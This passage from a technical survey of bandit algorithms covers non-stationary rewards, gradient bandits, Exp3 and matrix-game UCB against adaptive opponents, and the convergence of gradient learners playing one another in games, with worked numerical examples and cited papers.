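3. After each play, test that arm's rewards since the last restart for a change in their mean.
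4. If the test finds one, erase all records and start again.

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DAL*, extended the method to problems with many related arms or with side information. One of their two tests splits an arm's n rewards into an earlier and a later part, in every possible way. It compares both averages with the overall average and raises an alarm if

k · I(earlier, overall) + (n − k) · I(later, overall) ≥ ln(n^(3/2) / δ)

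for some split after k rewards. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Lai–Robbins bound, and δ controls the risk of a false alarm. With δ = 1/√T and 100,000 rounds, the test would notice A's fall from 0.6 to 0.3 after about 110 plays.

DAL had lower regret or higher reward than every rival in simulations of 50,000 rounds and on nine real datasets, including advertising clicks and Covid-19 treatments. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret has the optimal order √(ST) if successive changes are at least about √T rounds apart. The experiments did not enforce this spacing. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) observes that change-detection theory usually relies on some assumption like this to ensure that changes are detectable. DAL has no guarantee for gradual drift. It beat a discounting rule when the drift was slow and lost to it when the drift was fast.

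These tests provide less evidence about hidden improvements. For two arms and 100,000 rounds, DAL's formula spaces the forced plays about 118,000 rounds apart until the first restart, an interval longer than the run. Only the base algorithm's own exploration could then reveal that B has improved. In most of the simulations with abrupt changes, each change redrew a parameter that affects all the arms, so the rewards of the arm in use usually revealed the change.

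### What gradient bandits can do

A gradient bandit can get stuck when its action probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that its updates almost vanish. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) call this saturation in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*. They show that the noise in the updates vanishes along with their average, so random variation can't get the learner unstuck either.

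A recency-weighted baseline, which follows recent rewards instead of averaging all of them, can make the steps less noisy after a change. But like any baseline that doesn't depend on the arm just played, it doesn't change the average drift of D from a given starting point.

Garg and colleagues instead changed the update so that it adjusts only the preference of the arm just played, adding η(r − b), where b is the baseline. If b is still 0.6 when A's rewards drop to 0.3, A's preference falls by 0.03 per round at η = 0.1, and the probability of playing A falls to one half after about 230 rounds, compared with 25,000 under the usual update. In their experiments, this update did at least as well as the usual one. With this update, however, a baseline that adapts quickly hurts. If b follows recent rewards with a step of 0.1, it reaches 0.3 so soon that A's preference falls by only about 0.3 in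 total.

A probability floor prevents saturation directly. If the learner limits its preferences so that no arm's probability drops below 1%, recovery in the running example takes about 2,700 rounds. But the floor acts as a constant exploration rate, so the learner plays B in at least 1% of rounds on average, forever, and its regret in a fixed environment is linear again.

An entropy bonus, weighted by λ, does much the same more smoothly by rewarding the learner for spreading its choices. For two arms, the average change in D becomes 2ηp(1 − p)(μ_A − μ_B − λD), so D stops growing at (μ_A − μ_B)/λ. With λ = 0.02, A's probability levels off at 0.993, and after A's reward falls, the learner takes about 2,900 rounds to reach even odds. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) notes that the bonus keeps the learner from settling fully on the best arm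 unless λ decays or the learner drops the bonus. Neither is safe if rewards may drift at any time.

*Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss in each round by C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ, where λ is the weight, ξ measures how far the best policy has just moved, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the loss from lagging behind, and the second is the loss from needless randomness. The sum is smallest when λ is proportional to √ξ, so four times as much drift calls for twice the weight. The paper's method estimates drift from the learner's prediction errors, and it sped up recovery after abrupt changes in simulated control tasks. The bound applies to a learner that observes the full gradient in every round and keeps all probabilities above a floor, whereas a gradient bandit observes only one reward from one arm.

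*Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (Jali, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) proves a dynamic-regret bound for a learner that must sample. The learner restarts at fixed intervals and updates its softmax probabilities from running value estimates instead of single rewards. The bound grows like V^(1/6) · T^(5/6), which is about 12,000 for V = 0.3 and T = 100,000 rounds, compared with 1,440 for the optimal rate. Exp3.S, a relative of Exp3 tuned to the number of switches S, comes close to the optimal √(ST).

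There appears to be no dynamic-regret guarantee for the ordinary gradient bandit, even with an entropy bonus, a floor or a recency-weighted baseline. The logarithmic bounds of Baudry and colleagues, Lattimore, and Jia and Ouyang all require fixed mean rewards.

### Where the change comes from

*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) distinguishes restless bandits, whose rewards change independently of the learner, from rested ones, whose rewards change because of the learner's actions. The guarantees for windows, restarts and change detection in this section are for restless bandits. Wei and Luo, Chen and colleagues, and Zhang all assume that the environment fixes every reward function before the first round. Zhang adds that an environment that adapts to the learner would need its own definition of the variation budget.

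Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, where each action's reward is 0.6 higher if the opponent cooperates than if it defects. If the learner always cooperates, tit-for-tat never changes its move, and the total variation V is zero. If the learner alternates between the two actions, the mean rewards change by 0.6 in almost every round, for a total of nearly 6,000 over 10,000 rounds. The opponent follows the same rule in both cases, so V depends on the learner's behavior as much as on the environment.

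An exploring learner can therefore cause the changes it is trying to detect. If two learners both use change detection and one restarts, it plays every arm again, which changes the other's rewards. The other may then restart too, changing the first learner's rewards. The number of switches is then not guaranteed to stay small compared with T, and without that guarantee the bounds allow regret to grow linearly.

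## UCB against an opponent that adapts

UCB1's choices are predictable, so with two arms, an opponent can set the reward to 0 for the arm the learner is about to play and 1 for the other. The learner then earns nothing. Over T rounds the two arms' rewards add up to T, so always playing the better arm would have earned at least T/2. The learner's external regret is therefore at least T/2, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that chose arms by tossing a fair coin would earn 5,000 on average in those rounds.

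The opponent can keep UCB1's reward at 0 without observing the learner's choices. As long as every reward is 0, UCB1 alternates between the two arms, starting with A if ties go to A. It therefore earns nothing if A gives a reward only in even rounds and B only in odd rounds. A fixed schedule like this exists for every deterministic rule. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 does little better than UCB1, because the opponent can predict the greedy choice. The learner earns a reward only when a random pick lands on the other arm, about 500 times in 10,000 rounds.

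### How Exp3 avoids the trap

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, made no assumptions about where the rewards come from, except that they lie between 0 and 1. Their algorithm Exp3 gives each of the K arms a weight w, initially 1, and has one parameter γ between 0 and 1. In each round the learner does the following:

1. Give arm i the probability pᵢ = (1 − γ) · wᵢ / Σw + γ/K.
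2. Draw an arm from these probabilities, play it and observe the reward r.
3. Multiply the weight of the arm just played by exp(γr / (pK)), where p is the probability it had.

Step 1 keeps the opponent from knowing the choice in advance. The division by p in step 3 corrects for how rarely the learner sees some arms. If an arm has probability 0.1 and gives a reward of 1, the learner records 10 when it plays that arm and 0 when it plays another, so the recorded reward averages 1, the arm's true reward. A gradient bandit lacks this correction, which is why it returns so slowly to an arm it has nearly stopped playing.

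With γ = √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T)), the expected external regret is at most

2.63 · √(T · K ln K)

whatever the rewards are. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, γ is about 0.009 and the bound is 310. Exp3 therefore earns at least 4,690 on average against the opponent described above, provided that the opponent sets the rewards before the learner draws its arm.

This protection reduces reward when the means are fixed. In the running example, with means of 0.6 and 0.5 and ignoring noise, Exp3 tuned this way loses about 155 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 88 for UCB1. No algorithm can do much better than √T regret in the worst case. Auer and colleagues proved that for any learner and any T, there are K arms, even with fixed means, on which the learner's regret is at least of order √(KT). The best arm in their construction leads by only about √(K/T), which is too little to detect in T rounds. UCB1's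 logarithmic guarantee is compatible with this result because it assumes the gap stays constant as T grows.

### What low external regret achieves in a game

Suppose that all the agents in a game have low external regret. Let σ(a, b) be the share of rounds in which the first agent played a and the second played b. These shares form a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither agent would have gained by playing one fixed action throughout while the other's moves stayed the same. For the first agent, this means that for every action a′,

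Σ σ(a, b) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ σ(a, b) · u(a′, b)

where both sums run over all pairs (a, b). The difference between the two sides is the external regret per round, so if that regret tends to zero for every agent, the shares approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. They need not settle on any one member of it.

The set includes every Nash equilibrium, but it also includes patterns in which the agents' choices depend on each other. In Claus and Boutilier's game where matching actions give a reward of 10, two agents that switch together between the matching pairs earn 10 each, while a fixed action would earn only 5. Low regret also does not imply a good outcome. In their game with payoffs from −30 to 11, two agents that always play b earn 7 each and have no external regret, although both would earn 11 if they both played a.

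The conclusion is stronger for zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Each such game has a value v, the highest average payoff that the first agent can guarantee by randomizing. Auer and colleagues showed that an Exp3 learner's average payoff approaches at least v, even if it knows only its own actions and the range of payoffs. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses an identity that links regret to equilibrium. The sum of the two agents' external regrets, divided by T, equals the total they could gain if each switched from its average strategy to a best reply to the other's average strategy. This total is at most 0.062 after 10,000 rounds for two Exp3 learners with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1.

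None of this limits policy regret. Suppose Exp3 plays 10,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. In each round the opponent's move is already fixed, and defecting adds 0.2 to the learner's reward. Defecting also lowers the next reward by 0.6, but Exp3 attributes that loss to whichever action it plays next, so its weights shift steadily towards defection. If we ignore noise, the learner cooperates in about 800 rounds and earns about 2,300, while constant cooperation would earn 6,000. Its external regret is only about 160, but its policy regret is about 3,700.

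### Optimism about the whole payoff table

Exp3 treats the opponent's behavior as part of the weather. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, studied zero-sum games in which the learner also sees the opponent's action after each round. It doesn't know the payoff table, and it observes only a noisy payoff for the pair of actions just played. With m and k actions for the two agents, their version of UCB works as follows:

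1. For every pair of actions, keep the average payoff and the number n of times the pair has occurred, starting from zero.
2. Add √(2 ln(2T²mk) / max(1, n)) to each average.
3. Treat the raised table as the true one and compute the mixed strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff.
4. Draw an action from that strategy.

They measured the shortfall from the game's value, T·v minus the expected total reward, which is known as Nash regret. For true payoffs between 0 and 1, they proved that against any opponent it is at most

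1 + 2√(mkT · ln(2mkT²))

The opponent may even know the table and the learner's strategy in each round, though not the random draw.

Plain UCB fails here because it averages an arm's rewards over different actions of the opponent, so the arm has no fixed mean for its confidence interval to contain. Each pair of actions, one from each player, has a fixed mean reward, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each entry of the table. The strategy in step 3 is also random wherever the opponent could exploit a predictable choice.

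In each round of the proof, if every raised entry is at least as high as the true one, the raised table's value is at least v, and the learner's strategy guarantees at least that value in the raised table. Its true expected payoff can therefore fall below v by at most the amount the table overstates the payoffs that occur. That amount is at most twice their bonuses, and about one bonus in a typical round. Each time a pair of actions occurs, its bonus shrinks, so the opponent can make the learner fall below v only by revealing entries the learner was too optimistic about. The opponent can keep an entry hidden by never playing its action, but then the error in that entry doesn't lower the learner's payoff.

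UCB's optimism can prevent losses that Thompson sampling, a popular alternative, incurs. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff table at random in each round and plays the best strategy for it. O'Donoghue and colleagues constructed a game with one unknown entry, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and an opponent that never reveals it. The true entry is 1. In half of the rounds, Thompson sampling draws −1 and plays a needlessly cautious mixture, which loses 1 point half of the time. Its regret over T rounds is therefore T/4, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. An optimistic learner assumes that the entry is 1 and loses nothing.

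For two actions each and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 1,812, nearly six times Exp3's. (Nash regret never exceeds external regret, so Exp3's bound applies here too.) The experiments favor the matrix version. In rock-paper-scissors, it beat Exp3 head to head over 1,000 rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues also generated a random game with ten actions for the learner and five for the opponent. One opponent changed its strategy at random every 50 rounds, and the other always played the best reply to the learner's current strategy:

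| | Mean reward, changing opponent | Share of negative rewards | Mean reward, best-replying opponent | Share of negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain UCB** | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100% |
| **UCB for matrix games** | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| **Exp3** | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |

Plain UCB earned the most against the opponent that changed independently of UCB's play, but lost every round against the one that responded to it. The matrix version gives up some reward against weak opponents because it is designed only to achieve the game's value. If the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, Exp3 learns to play rock and earns an average of 0.4 per round. The matrix version moves towards the equilibrium mixture, which earns an average of zero.

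### From √T to logarithmic regret

Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, defend using the game's value as a benchmark. Over T rounds of rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can push a learner's external regret up to order √T, but it loses an amount proportional to T in the process, so no opponent interested in its own reward would do this.

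They also showed that UCB for matrix games can't improve on √T regret, even when each agent has only two actions. In their example, the learner gets a reward of 2/3 for one matching pair of actions, 1/3 for the other, and nothing when the actions don't match. The opponent plays close to its equilibrium strategy for about half the run. Some pairs then occur more often than others, so their bonuses differ, which shifts the learner's strategy away from equilibrium by about √(ln T / T). For the rest of the run, the opponent plays the best response to the shifted strategy.

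O'Donoghue and colleagues had conjectured that logarithmic regret is impossible against all opponents. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) achieves regret of order ln T, but against a lower benchmark, the payoff that the learner can guarantee with a single fixed action. Its algorithm, Maximin-UCB, raises the table as above and then plays the action whose worst payoff is highest. The learner can play predictably because the benchmark also uses a fixed action. In matching pennies, where the learner earns 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise, no single action guarantees more than 0, so the benchmark is 0 even though the game's value is 1/2. The benchmark equals the game's value if the game has an equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes.

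*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose regret against the game's value itself is of order (ln T)² for every finite zero-sum game and every opponent. The algorithm estimates an equilibrium, tracks which actions the opponent favors, and shifts its strategy slightly to exploit any imbalance. The resulting gain offsets the loss from estimation errors. The guarantee contains an unspecified constant that depends on the game, and the algorithm is slow to start because it assumes the maximum payoff for each pair of actions until that pair has occurred often enough. By the paper's formulas, a game with two actions per player requires 4,982 occurrences of each pair from round 279 on, and at most one of the four pairs can reach that number by round 10,000.

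These faster rates generally depend on seeing the opponent's actions. Independent learners see only their own rewards, and Zhang notes, citing Ito and colleagues, that √T regret is then unavoidable even within a fixed, finite set of games with two actions each. Independent learners can do better in special cases. Ito and colleagues proved that their regret is logarithmic if both agents use Tsallis-INF, a relative of Exp3, and the game has an equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes.

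Seeing each other's actions also affects how quickly the agents' current strategies can approach equilibrium. Low regret makes their average strategies approach equilibrium, but the strategies they play at each round may keep cycling, as they did when O'Donoghue and colleagues let two Exp3 learners play rock-paper-scissors. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026), if agents see only their own rewards, the expected distance from equilibrium after t rounds can shrink like t^(−1/2) for average play but only like t^(−1/3) for current play. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) proves that agents that see each other's actions can also achieve t^(−1/2) for current play, up to logarithmic factors.

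### Exploiting a mean-based learner

Randomizing keeps an opponent from predicting a learner's exact choice, but the opponent can still predict which actions the learner is moving toward. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2018) calls a learner mean-based if it almost never plays an action whose past record is clearly worse than another's. Formally, if one action would have earned at least κT less than another so far, the learner plays it with probability at most κ, where κ tends to zero as T grows. Exp3 is mean-based.

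A patient opponent can exploit this by building up a record and then changing its behavior. In the following game, the learner chooses a row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Opponent plays U | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 0.55, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **R** | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

If the opponent commits to one strategy, even a random one, and the learner plays the best reply, the opponent earns at most 0.5 per round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Suppose the opponent instead plays U for the first 5,000 rounds and D for the rest, while the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. During the first half, the learner plays L and the opponent earns 2,500. At the switch, L's total is 2,750, R's is 2,500 and M's is 0. R overtakes L after 500 more rounds, but M, now the best action by far, catches up with R only at the end of the run. After the switch,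 the opponent earns 250 while the learner still plays L and 4,500 while it plays R, which brings the opponent's total for the run to 7,250.

The learner earns 5,000, the same as it would have earned by always playing R or always playing M, so its external regret is zero. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses a game of this kind to prove that an opponent can gain an extra amount proportional to T against any mean-based learner. Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller can extract nearly all of a mean-based buyer's expected value.

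Low swap regret prevents the extra gain. Swap regret measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it played that action. Here, replacing R with M would have added 0.5 in each of 4,500 rounds. Deng and colleagues proved that the opponent can't do better in the long run than by committing to one strategy if the learner's swap regret per round tends to zero.

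This particular plan does not work against UCB1. The definition of a mean-based learner uses the reward an action would have given in every round, whereas UCB1 averages only the rewards from rounds in which it played the action. When its indices balance, it has played M only about 45 times by round 5,000. It plays M again within about 200 rounds of the switch and keeps playing it, because the new rewards soon outweigh so few old ones. An opponent that predicts UCB1's choices can still exploit it.

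### A leader whose follower is learning

Many opponents have no plan and are still learning. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a leader that chooses first and a follower that sees the choice and responds. Each observes its own noisy rewards but not the other's. In one example, a user learns how to prompt a chatbot while the chatbot learns how to respond. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader picks its best action, assuming the follower will respond with the follower's own best action.

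The equilibrium payoffs turn out to be too high a benchmark while both are learning. The proof uses two games that differ in a single entry, with the leader's payoff first and δ a tiny number:

| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a₁** | 0.6, δ | 0.2, 0 (or 2δ) |
| **Leader plays a₂** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the entry is 0, the follower's best response to a₁ is b₁, so the leader should play a₁, for an expected payoff of 0.6. If it is 2δ, the follower's best response to a₁ is b₂, and the leader should play a₂, which gives the follower 0.6. With δ of order 1/√T, T rounds are too few to distinguish the games reliably. Playing a₂ most of the time loses the leader at least 0.1 per round in the first game, and playing a₁ loses the follower nearly 0.6 per round in the second. Whatever algorithms the players use, at least one player has regret proportional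 to T in one of the games.

Donahue and colleagues therefore lowered the benchmark to allow for nearly optimal responses. Standard algorithms can still fail. Suppose a₁ gives the leader a reward of 0.6 if the follower plays b₁ and 0.2 if it plays b₂, while a₂ gives 0.5 and 0.4. The follower does better with b₁ in both cases, but it hasn't learned this yet and tries both responses equally often. If the leader explores during this time, it records an average of 0.4 for a₁ and 0.45 for a₂. It then commits to a₂ and gets 0.5 per round once the follower settles on b₁, although a₁ would give it 0.6.

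The remedy, ExploreThenUCB, has the leader play each of its actions a set number of times, discard all the rewards from this phase and only then start an ordinary UCB rule. If the follower responds nearly optimally to each action by then, the regret of both players is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of actions. No pair of algorithms can improve on this rate in general. The players may need about T^(2/3) trials of a pair of actions that is bad for both of them just to learn how the follower should respond, whereas a single learner never has to measure bad arms so precisely.

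The leader can start UCB at once if the two agents agree on which outcomes differ substantially, meaning that a difference of x between two outcomes for one agent is never more than L·x for the other. The follower's small mistakes then have a limited effect on the leader, which a wider UCB bonus can cover. Donahue and colleagues proved that, with this change, both agents have regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, even against the original Stackelberg benchmark. However, the leader has to know an upper limit on L, and a higher limit makes the bonus wider and the leader explore more.

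## Gradient bandit learners playing one another

When every agent in a game is a gradient bandit, each agent's mean rewards depend on preferences that the others are also adjusting. The outcome depends on how far the agents' interests agree. In the simplest case, every agent receives the same reward, so their interests agree completely.

*Characterizing Oblivious Common-Reward Multi-Player Bandits* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2026) studies players that don't know other players exist. In each round, every player picks one of its own arms, and all receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, whose mean depends on the combination of arms. The motivating example is an AI system in which separate controllers adjust prompts, document retrieval and tool use, and each sees only a single score for the final answer. Each player runs the standard gradient bandit algorithm.

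For two players with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the team's expected reward is

J = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b) · r(a, b), summing over all pairs of arms.

Player 1's preference for arm a affects only p₁. The derivative of J with respect to that preference is p₁(a) · (Q(a) − J), where Q(a) is arm a's mean reward under player 2's current policy. This is the single-agent formula with Q(a) in place of the fixed mean. Player 1's average update is therefore η times this derivative, and the same holds for player 2. Together, their average updates perform gradient ascent on the team's expected reward, although neither player's algorithm models the other player.

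Since J can't exceed 1, the climb must eventually slow down. For N players with d arms in total and a constant learning rate suited to the length of the run, Li and colleagues proved that the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

2√(2dN / T)

For two players with three arms each, the bound is 0.098 after 10,000 rounds. In the example below, the squared gradient starts at only about 0.01, so the bound is uninformative until roughly round 865,000.

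Even in a very long run, a small gradient doesn't imply a high reward, because the factor p₁(a) makes the gradient almost vanish whenever the players have nearly committed to some combination of arms, good or bad. The theorem also doesn't show that the players' preferences converge.

### A trap with three arms

Li and colleagues give an example in which the players reliably miss the best combination. Both receive the reward in the table:

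| | Player 2: arm 1 | Player 2: arm 2 | Player 2: arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: arm 1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Player 1: arm 2** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Player 1: arm 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 2 plays arm 3 with probability q, player 1 earns q on average from arm 3 and 0.9(1 − q) from either of the others. Arm 3 is better only if q is above 9/19, or about 0.47. Under uniform play, q starts at 1/3, so arm 3 earns 0.33 and the other arms earn 0.6. Each player therefore lowers its probability of playing arm 3, which makes the arm even less rewarding for the other. Under the expected updates, both probabilities fall to zero. The team ends up earning 0.9 per round instead of 1, so its regret grows by 1,000 every 10,000 rounds.

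Both players judge their own arms correctly, because arm 3 really is worse against a partner that is still exploring, as in Claus and Boutilier's game with penalties. The outcome also depends on the number of arms. If each player had only arms 1 and 3, uniform play would start at 1/2, just above the threshold, and the average motion would lead to the best pair. Adding a copy of arm 1 reverses this. With ten arms each, nine of them in the block, uniform play leads away from the best pair whenever the block pays more than 1/9.

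Lowering the learning rate keeps a single gradient bandit's regret low, but here it makes failure more likely because play follows the average motion more closely. Li and colleagues proved that with a learning rate of α/(t + 1), both players abandon arm 3 with probability at least 1 − Cα², where C is a constant and α is small enough to make this bound at least one half. The probability of failure therefore approaches 1 as α approaches 0.

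### When logarithmic regret returns

The single-agent result still holds if the reward table meets two conditions. The gradient must be large wherever the expected reward is well below the best possible, which rules out traps, and the noise in the updates must shrink as the gradient does. If both conditions hold with the same constants throughout the run, and the learning rate is low enough, the expected shortfall per round falls like 1/t and regret is O(log T).

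Li and colleagues proved this for tables in which only one combination of arms gives a nonzero reward. If the players use no baseline, a reward of zero leaves their preferences unchanged, so they learn only from the best combination, and no player's probability of choosing its part of that combination ever falls below its starting value. The guarantee is weak in practice. If two players have three arms each and the best pair gives a reward of 1, the theorem holds for learning rates up to about 0.009. At that rate, the regret bound after 10,000 rounds is about 8,370, compared with an expected regret of 8,889 for two players who choose at random throughout.

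The trap also disappears if each player has an arm that beats its other arms by a fixed margin whatever the other players do. This holds, for example, when the reward is mostly a sum of separate contributions with small interactions between them. But the constants in this second guarantee worsen as the sum of the learning rates grows, so the guarantee applies to a run of a given length and doesn't establish logarithmic regret in general.

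### Opposed interests: matching pennies

In matching pennies, player 1 earns 1 if the two choices match, and player 2 earns 1 if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose heads. Heads earns player 1 an average of q and tails earns 1 − q, a difference of 2q − 1. For player 2 the difference is 1 − 2p. The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2.

As in the single-agent case, the difference D between the two preferences grows on average by 2ηp(1 − p) times the difference between the mean rewards. A small change in D changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so for small η the average changes per round are

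change in p = 2η · p²(1 − p)² · (2q − 1)

change in q = −2η · q²(1 − q)² · (2p − 1)

If player 1 favors heads, player 2 moves towards tails. Once player 2 favors tails, player 1 moves towards tails as well, and player 2 then turns back to heads. In this average motion the quantity

S = 1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q))

stays constant, because the two players' contributions to its change cancel exactly. The path is thus a closed loop around the equilibrium. From p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, both probabilities swing between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Over a full loop each player earns an average of 1/2, exactly as at the equilibrium, so long-run average rewards don't reveal the cycling.

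Real learners take random steps, which widen the loop. In terms of D, the first part of S equals e^D + 2 + e^(−D). This curve bends upwards, so equally likely steps up and down raise it on average. With both players included, S grows on average by between η² and 2η² per round when η is small. Two learners that start exactly at the equilibrium have S = 8. With η = 0.05, the average of S is between 33 and 58 after 10,000 rounds, and on a loop of that size each probability swings as high as 96 to 98%.

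This effect can occur even when the steps aren't random. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) had two learners play rock-paper-scissors with exact payoffs. Both used multiplicative weights, a rule that multiplies each action's weight by the exponential of the step size times its payoff. With a step size of 0.1, their total divergence from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.2 in 2,000 rounds, because each finite step follows the tangent to the loop and lands slightly outside it.

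One remedy is to take a trial step, evaluate the gradients there, and apply them at the original point. In a continuous version of matching pennies with a step size of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grew from 1.41 to 3.83 over 200 ordinary gradient steps but fell to 0.52 with this method. The calculation uses exact gradients, which independent bandit learners don't have.

### Replicator dynamics

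Biologists use a similar equation, the replicator dynamics, to describe how the mix of behaviors in a population changes. The share of each behavior grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. For player 1 in matching pennies this gives

rate of change of p = p(1 − p) · (2q − 1)

Garrido-Merchán cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin that connects this equation to learning. If agents apply the gradient bandit's update to their probabilities instead of their preferences, their play over any fixed stretch of rescaled time approaches the replicator dynamics as the step size tends to zero.

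The gradient bandit's equation has a second factor of p(1 − p). This factor is 1/4 when p is 1/2 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a gradient bandit that almost always plays one action changes its policy far more slowly than the replicator dynamics would. Both equations produce closed loops in matching pennies. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the long-run average of a replicator path converges to equilibrium if every action's probability stays away from zero. But *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the average of the softmax gradient path does not converge to equilibrium in a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors.

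### Removing the extra factor

Hennes and colleagues show how much the extra factor matters against an opponent that doesn't learn. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of T rounds and tails for the rest. The learner wins 1 for a match, loses 1 otherwise, and observes what every action would have earned. Softmax policy gradient's regret grew roughly as √T, even with a learning rate chosen separately for each T. When the researchers added a third action that always loses, its regret grew linearly with T. The regret of Hedge, the all-actions form of multiplicative weights, stayed constant in practice.

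Their correction changes one line of the algorithm. Where the gradient bandit raises the preference of arm a by ηpₐ(μₐ − V) on average, neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD) leaves out pₐ:

Hₐ ← Hₐ + η(μₐ − V)

When each action has its own preference and the learner receives full feedback, this rule is identical to Hedge, so its external regret grows no faster than √T if the learning rate is tuned to the length of the run. "Neural" refers to the version in which a neural network computes the preferences.

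In the earlier drift example, where A had become worse than B by 0.2, a gradient bandit with η = 0.1 took about 25,000 rounds to return to even odds. If the learner sees the mean rewards of both arms, NeuRD lowers D from 6.9 by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per round, so D reaches zero after about 345 rounds.

Hennes and colleagues also tested opponents that were learning. In rock-paper-scissors, they changed the payoffs every 1,000 rounds and measured how much the players could gain by switching from their average strategies to best replies. This potential gain fell in every phase for NeuRD but leveled off for softmax policy gradient. They also trained neural networks on two small poker games and a bidding game, Goofspiel, reversing all payoffs at regular intervals. In all three games, NeuRD approached equilibrium faster, ended closer to it, and was less sensitive to the strength of the entropy regularization.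 These learners used estimates of the value of every action, which a bandit learner doesn't have.

A bandit learner can estimate the missing rewards by dividing each reward it receives by the probability of the arm it played, as Exp3 does. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) points out that this division cancels in the ordinary softmax update but remains in NeuRD, which makes NeuRD's updates much noisier. With η = 0.1, a reward of 1 from an arm with probability 0.001 changes D by 100 in one step, which would take the learner from almost never playing that arm to playing it almost every time.

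Their compromise divides by p + κ instead of p, or by 1 if p + κ is larger than 1. At κ = 0 the learner is NeuRD, and at κ = 1 it is close to an ordinary gradient bandit. In tests on catching a ball and balancing a pole, κ = 1 was roughly the best setting. Even at that setting, the compromise roughly matched softmax policy gradient at catching and did substantially worse at balancing. But these tasks had no other agents and their rules never changed, so the tests measured the harm from the extra noise but could not show any benefit from faster adaptation.

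### Where convergence is proved

Gradient learners do converge in some classes of games, including potential games. In a potential game, when one agent alone changes its action, a single function of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Games with a common reward are a special case, and so are many routing problems. Agents that follow their own payoff gradients therefore tend to increase the same function, whereas matching pennies has no such function.

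In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022) proved that if the points where the gradient vanishes are isolated, softmax learners with exact gradients approach Nash equilibrium in such games, including those with many situations. Bringing every agent's possible gain from deviating below x takes on the order of 1/(c²x²) steps, where c is the lowest probability that any agent gives to its current best replies along the way. Because c can be arbitrarily small, the learners may spend a very long time near a combination that isn't an equilibrium.

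Adding a log barrier to each agent's objective removes c from the bound. The barrier is λ times the average logarithm of the agent's action probabilities. It becomes a large penalty as any of them approaches zero, so the learners keep exploring, much as they do with an entropy bonus, and a larger λ makes them explore more. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) also uses a log barrier and shows that once the gradient is small enough, no agent in a game with a single situation can gain more than 2λ by deviating.

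The natural gradient is another option. For separate softmax preferences, it removes the same factor as NeuRD. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves convergence to equilibrium in the limit if the learning rate is constant and small enough. None of these results guarantees a good equilibrium. In the three-arm trap, earning 0.9 forever is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can improve on it alone.

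*On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves convergence for games in general, but only from nearby starting points. Its strongest result concerns strict equilibria, where each agent plays one action with certainty and would do worse by any change. If the agents start close enough to such an equilibrium and their learning rates are low enough, they reach it exactly after a finite number of updates, with probability as close to 1 as desired. This result doesn't cover matching pennies, which has no strict equilibrium.

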